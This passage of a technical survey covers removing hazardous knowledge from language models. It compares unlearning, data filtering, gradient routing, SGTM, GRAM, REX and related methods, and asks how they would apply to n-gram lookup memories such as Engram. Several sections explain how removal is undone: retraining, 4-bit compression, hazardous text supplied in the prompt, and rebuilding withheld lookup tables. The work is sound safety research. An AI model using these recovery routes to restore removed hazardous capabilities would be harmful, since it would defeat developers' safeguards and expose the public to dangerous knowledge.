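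### From readable records to trained vectors

Several of these findings should apply to lookup memories such as Engram. The most important is that a separate store doesn't by itself keep knowledge out of the backbone. Zhao and colleagues had to change the loss to discourage the weights from learning the same facts. Engram's published training makes no such change, although training may push its backbone less to learn facts the table already supplies.

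The problem of the second record also applies to an n-gram memory. The "Seat of Government" record corresponds to rows for another wording of the same fact, which a developer might forget to clear. The problem may be worse in an n-gram memory because Engram's rows contain no text. Someone with a database can search for "Washington, D.C." and review every record that gives it as a value, but a developer can't search Engram's rows for an answer in the same way.

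Raeesi and Roed's three conditions (the full table, the table with selected rows cleared, and no table) would make a useful test for Engram. An LMLM still writes normal sentences without its database, but Engram's backbone never trained without its table, so Engram's results with no table would be harder to interpret.

The guarantee that deleting a record leaves every other record intact doesn't apply to Engram, because its phrases share rows. Clean deletion can still be possible when storage is shared. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a memory that adds several facts together in one vector. To delete a fact, the program recalculates exactly what that fact added and subtracts it. Recall of the deleted fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, while recall of the other facts stayed at about 84%.

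That works because the memory stores facts from the text the model is currently reading, and a fixed rule determines what each fact adds. But Engram's rows come from many small training updates. Each update depended on the state of the whole model at the time, and the finished table doesn't record which text caused which update. A developer could clear or adjust a row, but could not work out what one dangerous document contributed by rereading that document.

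A developer can also keep an external store on its own servers when it releases the model's weights. Engram's table is harder to withhold, because the released model needs it to work properly.

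## Whether removed knowledge comes back with further training

A low score on questions about a removed subject is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from a model's weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's hidden states as it runs but leaves its weights unchanged, so everything the model knew is still in them. With this method, Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

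Further training is a harder test, and most unlearning methods have done badly on it. All the results so far come from models without a large lookup memory. One experiment from June 2026 comes close to testing such a memory because it edits the table of token embeddings that every language model has.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

In the retraining test introduced earlier, Deeb and Roger train the unlearned model on one group of removed facts, T, and test it on another, V. The facts have to be independent of each other, so that any recovery on V comes from information still in the weights.

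Finding independent facts takes much of the effort. Deeb and Roger used the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and a reduced version of WMDP. They reduced WMDP because some of its questions rely on the same information and others test skills rather than facts. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, four for retraining and one for testing. They used plain text to remove the facts from Llama 3 8B and multiple-choice questions to retrain it, since unlearning should remove a fact regardless of its format.

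They tried three methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. Their measure was

recovery rate = (accuracy on V after unlearning and retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

This is the source of the 88% figure from 2024. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on all three sets when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. RepNoise, a method designed to make retraining difficult, also failed once the researchers had tried enough training settings.

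The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the retrained model scored about 62%. A model that had lost all of this knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. Measured from that 25% baseline, the retrained model would still have regained about 81% of its knowledge.

The results differed for a fourth set, the birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning just before the unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods but still high for RMU. A model that had never learned these birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods seem to have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks of invented facts,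 such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge that a model learned in its main training.

### Compression to 4 bits

Sometimes the knowledge returns without any further training. Operators often compress a model before running it, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so compression rounds each weight to the nearest one. If unlearning changed a weight by much less than the gap between these values, compression will usually round it to the same value it would have had without unlearning.

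Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, calculated how small these changes tend to be. Suppose a developer changes n weights and allows the loss on ordinary text to rise by at most ε. The change to each weight is then at most about

√(2ε / (n·F))

where F is the average sensitivity of that loss to the weights in question. For Llama-3.1-8B, with all 8 billion weights changing, ε = 0.02 and F around 1, the limit is 0.0000022. The narrowest gap between levels is about 0.00084, almost 400 times as wide.

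They then applied several unlearning methods to two models and compressed the resulting models. The table shows some of the WMDP scores. NPO is the negative preference optimization mentioned earlier, and GU+SimNPO combines a variant of it with a restriction meant to protect other knowledge.

| Method | Model and subject | Original score | After unlearning | After compression | MMLU after unlearning (original) |
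|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3% | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% (60.3%) |
| NPO | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3% | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% (60.3%) |
| MANSU | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% (60.3%) |
| GU+SimNPO | Qwen3-8B, cybersecurity | 53.7% | 33.3% | 44.3% | 71.5% (74.1%) |
| MANSU | Qwen3-8B, cybersecurity | 53.7% | 49.7% | 46.4% | 72.1% (74.1%) |

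Compression undid more than half of what GU+SimNPO had achieved on cybersecurity. On Llama and biology, no method lost more than 5 points to compression, and some lost nothing. These effects are smaller than in a 2025 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, which Sadhu and colleagues cite as reporting up to 83% recovery.

Sadhu and colleagues designed MANSU to address this problem. It identifies the feed-forward layers that contribute most to answers on the unwanted subject, then trains only ten of them, leaving alone the weights that ordinary text depends on most. If a weight change is too small to survive rounding, MANSU then enlarges it to match the gap between rounding levels. In all eight main comparisons, the compressed model scored lower on the unwanted material than the uncompressed one.

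MANSU's changes survive compression, but they leave scores well above chance. The biology score of 39% is well above guessing, and on Qwen3-8B the score fell from 80.3% but was still 58.1% after compression. Sadhu and colleagues also repeated the tracing and found that the edited layers no longer contributed to the answers as they had before. This shows that the weights had changed, but a model can lose one way of reaching an answer and still keep the information. Retraining is also a harder test than compression, because it moves the weights toward the lost facts, whereas the rounding in compression is unrelated to them.

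Under the formula, clearing a few rows of a lookup memory is a better choice than adjusting many. A cleared row stays at zero because the 4-bit format in these tests has a level at exactly zero. If a developer only adjusts rows, the changes must be large enough to survive conversion to that format. The 48 rows that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fetches for one token hold 12,288 numbers. With n = 12,288 and Llama's values for the rest, the limit rises to about 0.0018, roughly twice the gap. Removing a whole subject could mean adjusting billions of numbers, which brings back the original problem. Rarely used rows should tolerate larger changes, though, because the model seldom reads them when processing ordinary text.

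### Erasing knowledge from the token embeddings

Suslik and colleagues tested whether knowledge comes back partly because unlearning methods ignore the token embeddings. Their method, EMBER, starts with 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about a subject and 300 neutral ones. It puts the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences side by side in a matrix E and looks for an approximation

E ≈ ZY

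Each column zᵢ of Z is a direction that several embeddings share, and the entry Yᵢₜ is the amount of direction i in the embedding of token t. EMBER keeps only the largest 1% of the entries for each direction, so each direction is kept for only a small group of tokens. It then selects directions that are, on average, more than twice as strong in tokens found only in the subject's sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model describes what each group of tokens has in common, without being given the subject, and then judges whether the description fits the subject.

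For the tokens found only in the subject's sentences, EMBER replaces each embedding eₜ with

eₜ − δ·Σ Yᵢₜzᵢ

where the sum covers the selected directions and δ sets the strength. Values of δ above 1 subtract more than the estimated component, and they often worked better. Usually only one to three directions passed the selection, and EMBER never changed more than 174 of Llama's roughly 128,000 embeddings for one subject.

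Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with RMU, with CRISP, and with SNMF, a method that finds features in the feed-forward layers and removes them from the weights. They tried these combinations on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with 18 subjects, including baseball, World War II, heroin and uranium. To test relearning, they trained all the weights on paragraphs about the subject that left out direct answers to the test questions, which had four options each.

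| Model and method | Subject, before retraining | Subject, after retraining | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 84.4% | – | 92.4% | 65.0% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% | 62.2% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% | 62.0% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% | 59.3% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% | 60.4% |
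| Gemma, original | 73.3% | – | 89.2% | 54.2% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 72.4% | 50.3% |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 80.8% | 51.8% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 82.0% | 53.2% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 37.7% | about 44% | 77.8% | 51.0% |

RMU on Llama is the clearest case. Before retraining, the model scored slightly below chance both with and without EMBER, so the two versions would have looked the same on an ordinary benchmark. After retraining, one version scored 70% and the other 47%.

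EMBER did little harm to general ability. By itself, it lowered MMLU by 1.4 points on Llama and 0.5 on Gemma. When it was combined with other methods, MMLU was usually slightly higher than with those methods alone, probably because those methods could then make gentler changes. Scores for fluency and following instructions fell by at most 0.05 from about 1.95.

The damage was mostly confined to words closely tied to the subject. After knowledge of Valentine's Day was removed, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. Gemma could still discuss Prince Harry after knowledge of Harry Potter was removed.

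It is less clear that the embeddings stored the knowledge. Editing them alone cut Llama's score from 84.4% to 45.8%, while random noise of the same size in the same embeddings cut it only to 76.9%, so the particular directions edited clearly matter. But they may matter because the later layers need them to recognize the subject.

In a smaller experiment on five subjects, Suslik and colleagues edited only the embeddings and left every attention and feed-forward weight unchanged. Retraining raised Llama's score from 40.8% to 52.6%, compared with 67.9% after RMU and retraining. The untouched layers had presumably kept most of their information about baseball or Harry Potter, but two passes of retraining were not enough to restore access to it. Some of EMBER's resistance to relearning may therefore come from blocking access to information that is still in the model, and longer training might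 restore that access.

Even so, this is the nearest tested case to removal from a lookup memory. The embeddings are a table learned with the rest of the model, and the text alone determines which row the model reads. The results suggest that unlearning the backbone may not be enough, since the embeddings, which other methods ignored, made relearning much easier. An n-gram memory adds hundreds of millions of rows that such methods would also ignore.

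EMBER's results are encouraging for anyone who wants to remove hazardous knowledge from a lookup table. EMBER took 7 to 18 seconds to find the components for a subject and about a second to subtract them, and it left most of each embedding intact.

Doing the same in Engram would be harder. Llama's table has one row per token, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's has about 768 million rows, each shared by many phrases. Dangerous phrases may also be too rare for their rows to show clear shared directions, and Suslik and colleagues warn that narrow or rare subjects may be poor targets even for EMBER. Their edits also apply only to English tokens, so they miss other languages.

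### What a developer would have to clear

In a model with Engram, knowledge can stay available through four parts.

| Part | What it contributes | What happens if a developer changes only this part |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Learned content for each phrase | Other wordings and the backbone may still supply the fact |
| Projections (W_K and W_V) | Turn fetched rows into a key and a value | The rows keep their contents, and every other phrase also depends on these matrices |
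| Gate | Sets how much of the value enters the backbone | The rows keep their contents, and further training can open the gate again |
| Backbone | Embeddings, attention and experts, which may hold a second copy | The table may still supply the fact |

Facts are most likely stored in the rows and the backbone. Closing a gate or changing a projection would mostly suppress what the rows contain.

Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss facts if an unlearning method has hidden each one in a different part of the model, such as a different layer. This weakness matters for models with large lookup memories. To see how serious it was, they taught a set of birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some people's birthdays and not others'. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining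 quickly raised accuracy on the withheld birthdays to 83%.

The test passed, but the same set of layers hid all the birthdays. In an n-gram memory, each phrase has its own rows. Suppose a developer blocks "Ottawa" by changing the rows for "capital of canada" and blocks "Lima" by changing the rows for "capital of peru", much as EngramEdit overrides a fact. Retraining on Peru would change Peru's rows and perhaps the backbone, but the block on "Ottawa" could stay in place. The model would then still fail the question about Canada, and a tester would wrongly conclude that "Ottawa" had been removed.

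A test on a lookup memory therefore needs a version in which the changed rows neither supply the answer nor block it. The test itself also needs checking, which the tester could do by deliberately hiding some harmless facts in this row-by-row way and seeing whether retraining recovers them. If it doesn't, a low score on other facts is weak evidence that they are gone.

### The missing experiment

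As of December 6, 2026, searches had found no published attempt to remove from a trained lookup memory the kind of knowledge that WMDP measures. Unlearning work continues on models without such a memory. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports WMDP results for Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B.

A fair experiment would start with one model that has a lookup memory and compare four changed versions:

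1. The developer clears the rows for the subject and leaves the backbone alone.
2. The developer unlearns the subject in the backbone and leaves the table alone.
3. The developer does both.
4. The developer clears the same number of unrelated rows that ordinary text uses about as often.

Each version would go through the same retraining on one group of facts and the same test on another. If the first version recovered and the third did not, that would mean the backbone had kept usable copies and both parts needed cleaning. If the first version still scored near chance, the table probably held the only usable copy, which would be the best result for lookup memories. The second version would show how much knowledge a table can still supply after developers' current unlearning methods are applied. The fourth would separate the effect of losing particular knowledge from the general disruption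 of removing part of the table.

The questions also need to be divided carefully. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) splits each WMDP subject at random into four sets. It uses two of them, with 20% and 30% of the questions, to locate the knowledge, another 30% to make its removal harder to undo, and the last 20% only for the final test. This prevents a method from scoring well just because its developer tuned it on the test questions. A relearning experiment would need another set for retraining, and a random split wouldn't be enough, because Deeb and Roger found that WMDP questions overlap.

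Small test sets are another problem. One fifth of the biology questions is about 255, which leaves a margin of error of up to 6 points. One fifth of the chemistry questions is only about 82, which leaves a margin of up to 11 points, so an experiment could easily miss a small recovery in chemistry.

Besides accuracy on the target subject after retraining, the experiment should measure scores on MMLU and the subjects closest to the target, on reworded questions and questions in other languages, and after compression. With a small model and a harmless subject, researchers could also train a copy on data that excludes the subject. This would show how fast a model learns the subject when it has no earlier knowledge to recover, a baseline that relearning tests usually lack.

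### Tables built outside the model

Someone could still replace a table that passed these tests. Engram's rows come from the model's own training, but two methods from 2026 build a table separately and connect it to a model.

In *TF-Engram*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected phrases from web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers and turned each one into a vector with an existing text-embedding model. Each phrase has its own entry in the lookup table, so there are no hash collisions. The researchers attached such a table to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, without changing its weights. Building 100 million entries took about two hours on one workstation, and the table takes up 216 gigabytes.

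The average score on ten benchmarks rose from 57.6 to 59.4, and MMLU rose from 53.7 to 56.2. Scores fell slightly on two tests that depend more on context than on knowledge. The gains are modest, and broad exams don't measure how many specific facts the table supplied. Ma and colleagues built their table to add general knowledge and did not use it to restore anything a developer had removed.

*Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes the table's contents from a larger model. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the million most common phrases of each length from two to four tokens and saved its hidden state at the end of each phrase, which took about three hours on one A100 accelerator. They then trained a smaller model from scratch with the table attached and frozen, so the model learned how to use the table but could not change it. With 2.8 billion trainable weights,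 the smaller model averaged 53.86 on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.43 with an ordinary Engram table and 51.95 with experts alone.

The smaller model learned to use its table during its main training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that one could attach a new table to a finished model, with some training of the projections and gates, but they leave this to future work. Their table also covers only common phrases, and the most dangerous phrases are probably rare.

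Deleting from a grafted table would be more precise than deleting from Engram's, because each entry belongs to one phrase. But the model uses the longest phrase that matches, so if someone deleted the entry for "the rosetta stone", it would use the one for "rosetta stone". If both were deleted, it would use the ordinary hashed rows reserved for unmatched phrases. Those rows are trained only on text where no entry matches, so they would probably contain little about the Rosetta Stone.

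For open-weight models, these methods weaken the protection a developer gets from withholding all or part of a table. Someone could build a replacement without the developer's original rows, though they would still need text that covers the missing subject or another model that contains that knowledge. The developer has no control over what other people's tables contain.

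## Training a model to keep hazardous knowledge in a removable part

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge after training has spread it through a model's weights, and further training usually restores much of it. A developer who controls the training can instead leave hazardous text out, or steer what the model learns from it into a part that the developer can later delete. The main experiments used models without a large lookup memory, so any conclusion about Engram drawn from them is an inference.

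### Leaving the text out

Filtering the training text is the simplest of these approaches, and researchers measure the others against it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". If it finds at least two, it can either drop the document or pass it to a small classifier. For most of the training text, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

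The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored about as well as guessing when the questions were posed as text to complete. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's hidden states when the subject comes up, worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

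Filtering affects only what a model can recall. When O'Brien and colleagues put hazardous information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defense they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

A filter can also be more selective than this one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens reduces an unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents does, with less harm to other abilities. But filtering withholds the knowledge from every user. A vaccine laboratory that needed the missing virology would need a second model, which could cost as much to train as the first.

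### Gradient routing

To keep the knowledge for some users, a developer can train the model on hazardous text but control which weights learn from it. Training computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only this step. For a neuron with activation a, they replaced the output with

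m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output is always a, so the model's prediction stays the same. When the mask m is 1, training proceeds as usual, and when it is 0, no correction passes back through the neuron. A developer can set m to 0 for hazardous text everywhere except in a chosen region, so that mainly this region learns from the text.

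In one experiment, a model with 303 million weights could learn to predict the word "California" only through a single entry of its hidden state in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry also favored "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted how the model learned those words.

This effect is called absorption. Once a region of the model has learned something useful about a subject, it also helps predict related unlabeled text. That leaves less error to correct, so training changes the rest of the model less. Absorption could make gradient routing less sensitive to missed labels than filtering is, because a hazardous document without a label may still mostly train the removable region.

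Cloud and colleagues also tried to isolate virology in a model with 700 million weights. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed the learning at those tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons damaged the whole model at first, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little web text and retrained it on two biology documents. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text but only 0.03 above on web text.

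The difference was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 chosen tokens out of the measurement, so the neurons had absorbed more than those words. But retraining on two documents is a mild test of relearning. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, when every story had the right label, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing was no more durable than RMU once the researchers allowed for the general damage gradient routing had done. Gradient routing did better than filtering only when some labels were missing.

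### SGTM and mislabeled text

Missing labels are common in practice. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of several thousand feed-forward neurons in each layer for the target subject. Earlier gradient routing let some weights outside the chosen region learn from hazardous text. SGTM blocks the updates to those weights directly, and its rules depend on how the text is labeled.

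| Training text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target subject | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as ordinary | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabeled | On | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model still works because it was trained to run without them on the text labeled as ordinary. Engram's backbone was not trained to run without its table, which is one reason its scores with the table off are hard to interpret.

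Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabeled text leaks into the other weights by training a small model on English and Spanish stories and then removing Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

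Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The researchers also found that unlabeled Spanish text affected the reserved weights far more strongly than English text did, which supports the absorption explanation.

In a more realistic test, researchers removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

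| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Recovering the removed knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps with SGTM as with RMU. An SGTM model was also about as hard to retrain as a model trained with the articles filtered out, which is a more informative comparison. Recovery took about two thirds as many biology tokens as the training text contained.

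The method also made the model slightly worse at general text, and making up the difference would take about 5% more training. When the researchers adjusted for this, SGTM's resistance was close to the weaker filter's. Their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so they measured only how well the models predicted text.

### GRAM and several versions of one model

SGTM produces two models from one training run, one with the reserved weights and one without. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every feed-forward layer for each subject. The layer's output is

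y = E₀(x) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(x)

where E₀ is the general part of the layer, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

Text about virology turns on the virology module, which always learns from it. The general weights learn from only some of this text, about half in the main experiment. On general text, the model sometimes runs with a random module turned on, so that it learns to work with or without the module.

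The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. The model has four modules that can each be on or off, which gives 16 possible versions. Filtering the training data instead would require a separate training run for each version.

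Roland and colleagues scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through training. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. Even a perfect removal would not score zero, because general skill in English helps with any story.

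The 800-million-weight model also came close to matching filtering. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed subject recovered little of it, while the same amount undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training. This attack was small compared with the one in the SGTM experiment, which used up to 92 million tokens.

GRAM had its largest advantage over filtering when the researchers removed half the labels at random. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). The comparison doesn't test what happens when a classifier consistently misses one kind of hazardous document, as a real one might.

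The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In these tests, the researchers kept the virology module and removed the other three subjects. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects, and fine-tuning recovered less of that knowledge. But Roland and colleagues caution in a blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. They trained only one model of each type at 2 billion and 5 billion weights.

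A company could use GRAM to serve different versions of a model to different customers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that gets the virology module while other users do not. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would keep the hazardous knowledge confined to its modules.

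### REX and finished models

Unlike SGTM and GRAM, REX starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. To choose which experts to copy, it counts how often the router picks each expert i on hazardous text and on ordinary text, and takes the difference:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(ordinary)

The procedure then has five steps:

1. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest differences and add the copies as new experts. Weaken the originals by multiplying their output by a fixed factor, such as 0.5.
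2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text may update only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones, while both update the router. Attention and the embeddings stay frozen.
3. During this training, add two losses that steer the router. One favors giving the new experts at least 75% of the routing weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on ordinary text. The other keeps their scores on ordinary text too low for the router to pick them.
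4. Delete the new experts.
5. Apply RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers to clean up what is left.

The percentages in step 3 are the settings for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three models in the experiments. For that model, Jin and colleagues kept the copied experts fixed, so training on the hazardous text in step 2 changed only the router.

They then fine-tuned the resulting models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science examples removed. The scores below are for the biology part of WMDP.

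| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU as a separate method | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX without the cleanup | 62.9% | – |
| REX's cleanup without moving or deleting experts | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned after deletion | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Deleting the new experts was not enough, because it left the score at 62.9%. Most of the fall to 32.4% came from the RMU cleanup. The two other models scored 64.3% and 70.2% after the same deletion.

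The main result, a rise from 32.4% to only 42.8%, applies to a developer who puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the whole model and deletes them again before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, and fine-tuning the model without them raised its score to 63.0%, almost exactly its score before the cleanup. The fine-tuning examples left out the life sciences, so they are unlikely to have taught the model the answers. The cleanup had probably suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights, while deleting the experts had a lasting effect.

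The same happened with Intern-S2, which scored 64.3% before the cleanup and returned to 64.6%. In Gemma 4, part of the cleanup's effect remained. REX still did better than unlearning alone in every case, but these tests did not include an attacker who trains the released model on hazardous text.

It is also unclear how much of the knowledge the new experts contain. Putting them back after the cleanup raised Qwen3.5's score by 48.4 points, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the knowledge is stored there. But deleting the same experts before the cleanup had lowered the score by only 18.9 points. Some of the 48.4-point gain may come from the new experts giving hazardous text a route around the layers RMU had damaged. On Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely changed the score, so the new experts clearly matter for the subject.

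The deletion also removed useful knowledge. On the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, Qwen3.5's score fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its score on the other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Fine-tuning with the new experts attached raised the public version's biology and health score to 72.8%. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on these subjects after cleanup alone and 68.2% after the full procedure. A developer would therefore have to give up much of the public model's ordinary biology knowledge to get the more lasting removal.

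The full version, for authorized users, scored 81.7% on WMDP biology after fine-tuning, close to the original model's 84.0%.

### Separate weights for each document

A developer may not know in advance which subjects will prove dangerous. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a design that gives each document its own selection of neurons. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) develops the design further and uses it to train a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. For each article, a random-number generator selects 100 sinks to turn on based on the title, and the same title always gives the same selection.

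The method blocks no gradients, so the shared neurons receive updates from every article. Ghosal and colleagues explain that these updates interfere with one another. An article's sinks receive far fewer competing updates, so they learn the facts particular to that article first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that appear in many articles still accumulate in the shared neurons.

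To test deletion, the researchers switched from an article's sinks to those of the most similar article. The model mostly lost facts that only the original article contained and kept those that other articles repeated. Its results were close to those of a model trained without the article. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the deletion survived a retraining attack that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

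This precision is a drawback for hazardous knowledge. If ten documents describe the same procedure, deleting one would probably leave the procedure in the shared neurons. A developer could treat all ten as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books, but would have to group them before training.

Each sink is also shared by about one article in 80, or 75,000 articles, so permanently erasing one article's 100 sinks would slightly affect many others. The operator can avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged and never turning on that article's combination of sinks, but anyone with the weights could still turn it on. The system also has to work out which article a question is about before it can use the sinks.

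Grimes, Kuo and colleagues apply a similar idea to fine-tuning in *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*. Their adapters store what a model learns from each document in a small separate set of weights, and an operator can include or exclude documents for each query. The paper reports strong results on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Excluding a document removes only what the adapter learned from it, so this method would not remove hazardous knowledge that the model acquired in its main training.

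### Adapting these methods to a lookup memory

With an n-gram memory, a developer could update only the table when training on hazardous text. But ordinary text uses many of the same phrases, so deleting every row that hazardous text had changed would damage much of the table.

A separate, reserved table would avoid this. Only the table's rows and its own projections and gate would learn from text labeled as hazardous. The model would train on ordinary text without the reserved table, as in SGTM, and the developer would leave the table out of the public release. Limited-memory language models similarly keep facts out of the weights by excluding looked-up values from the loss. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with a reserved table of this kind.

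Users don't label their questions, so the model would need another way to determine when to use the reserved rows. The phrase "in the cell" would fetch them in a school biology lesson as well as in a dangerous protocol. REX's routing losses suggest training the gate to open on hazardous text and close on everything else. The phrase would then select the row, and the subject of the text would determine how much of the row entered the backbone.

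This design would probably be weaker than GRAM. A GRAM module computes its output from the hidden state, so it can learn to respond to a combination of facts from different parts of a text. A row contributes the same vector, scaled up or down, wherever its phrase occurs. If the backbone were blocked from learning from hazardous text, the model might never learn hazardous knowledge that depends on a longer context. The public version would then be safer, but the authorized version would be less useful. If the developer let the backbone learn from some hazardous text, as GRAM does, that knowledge could end up in the backbone.

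Absorption might also be weaker in an n-gram memory. In SGTM and GRAM, the reserved weights are on for all unlabeled text, so they can help predict it and absorb what the model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, which activates only one module per layer at a time. In an n-gram memory, an unlabeled document would fetch trained rows only where it shared phrases with labeled documents. A hazardous document in French might share almost no phrases with a labeled English collection, and the backbone would then learn from it as usual.

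A product-key memory should suit these methods better, because the model could fetch the same rows for documents on the same subject even when their wording differs. A developer could add a reserved table with its own half-keys and apply REX's losses to the scores used to select rows.

Either kind of table would have the same problem as REX if it were added to a model that has already been trained. The old weights would still contain hazardous knowledge, including in the token embeddings, which EMBER's results suggest can help a model relearn a subject. The developer would have to clean the old weights too, and fine-tuning mostly undid REX's cleanup on two of the three models.

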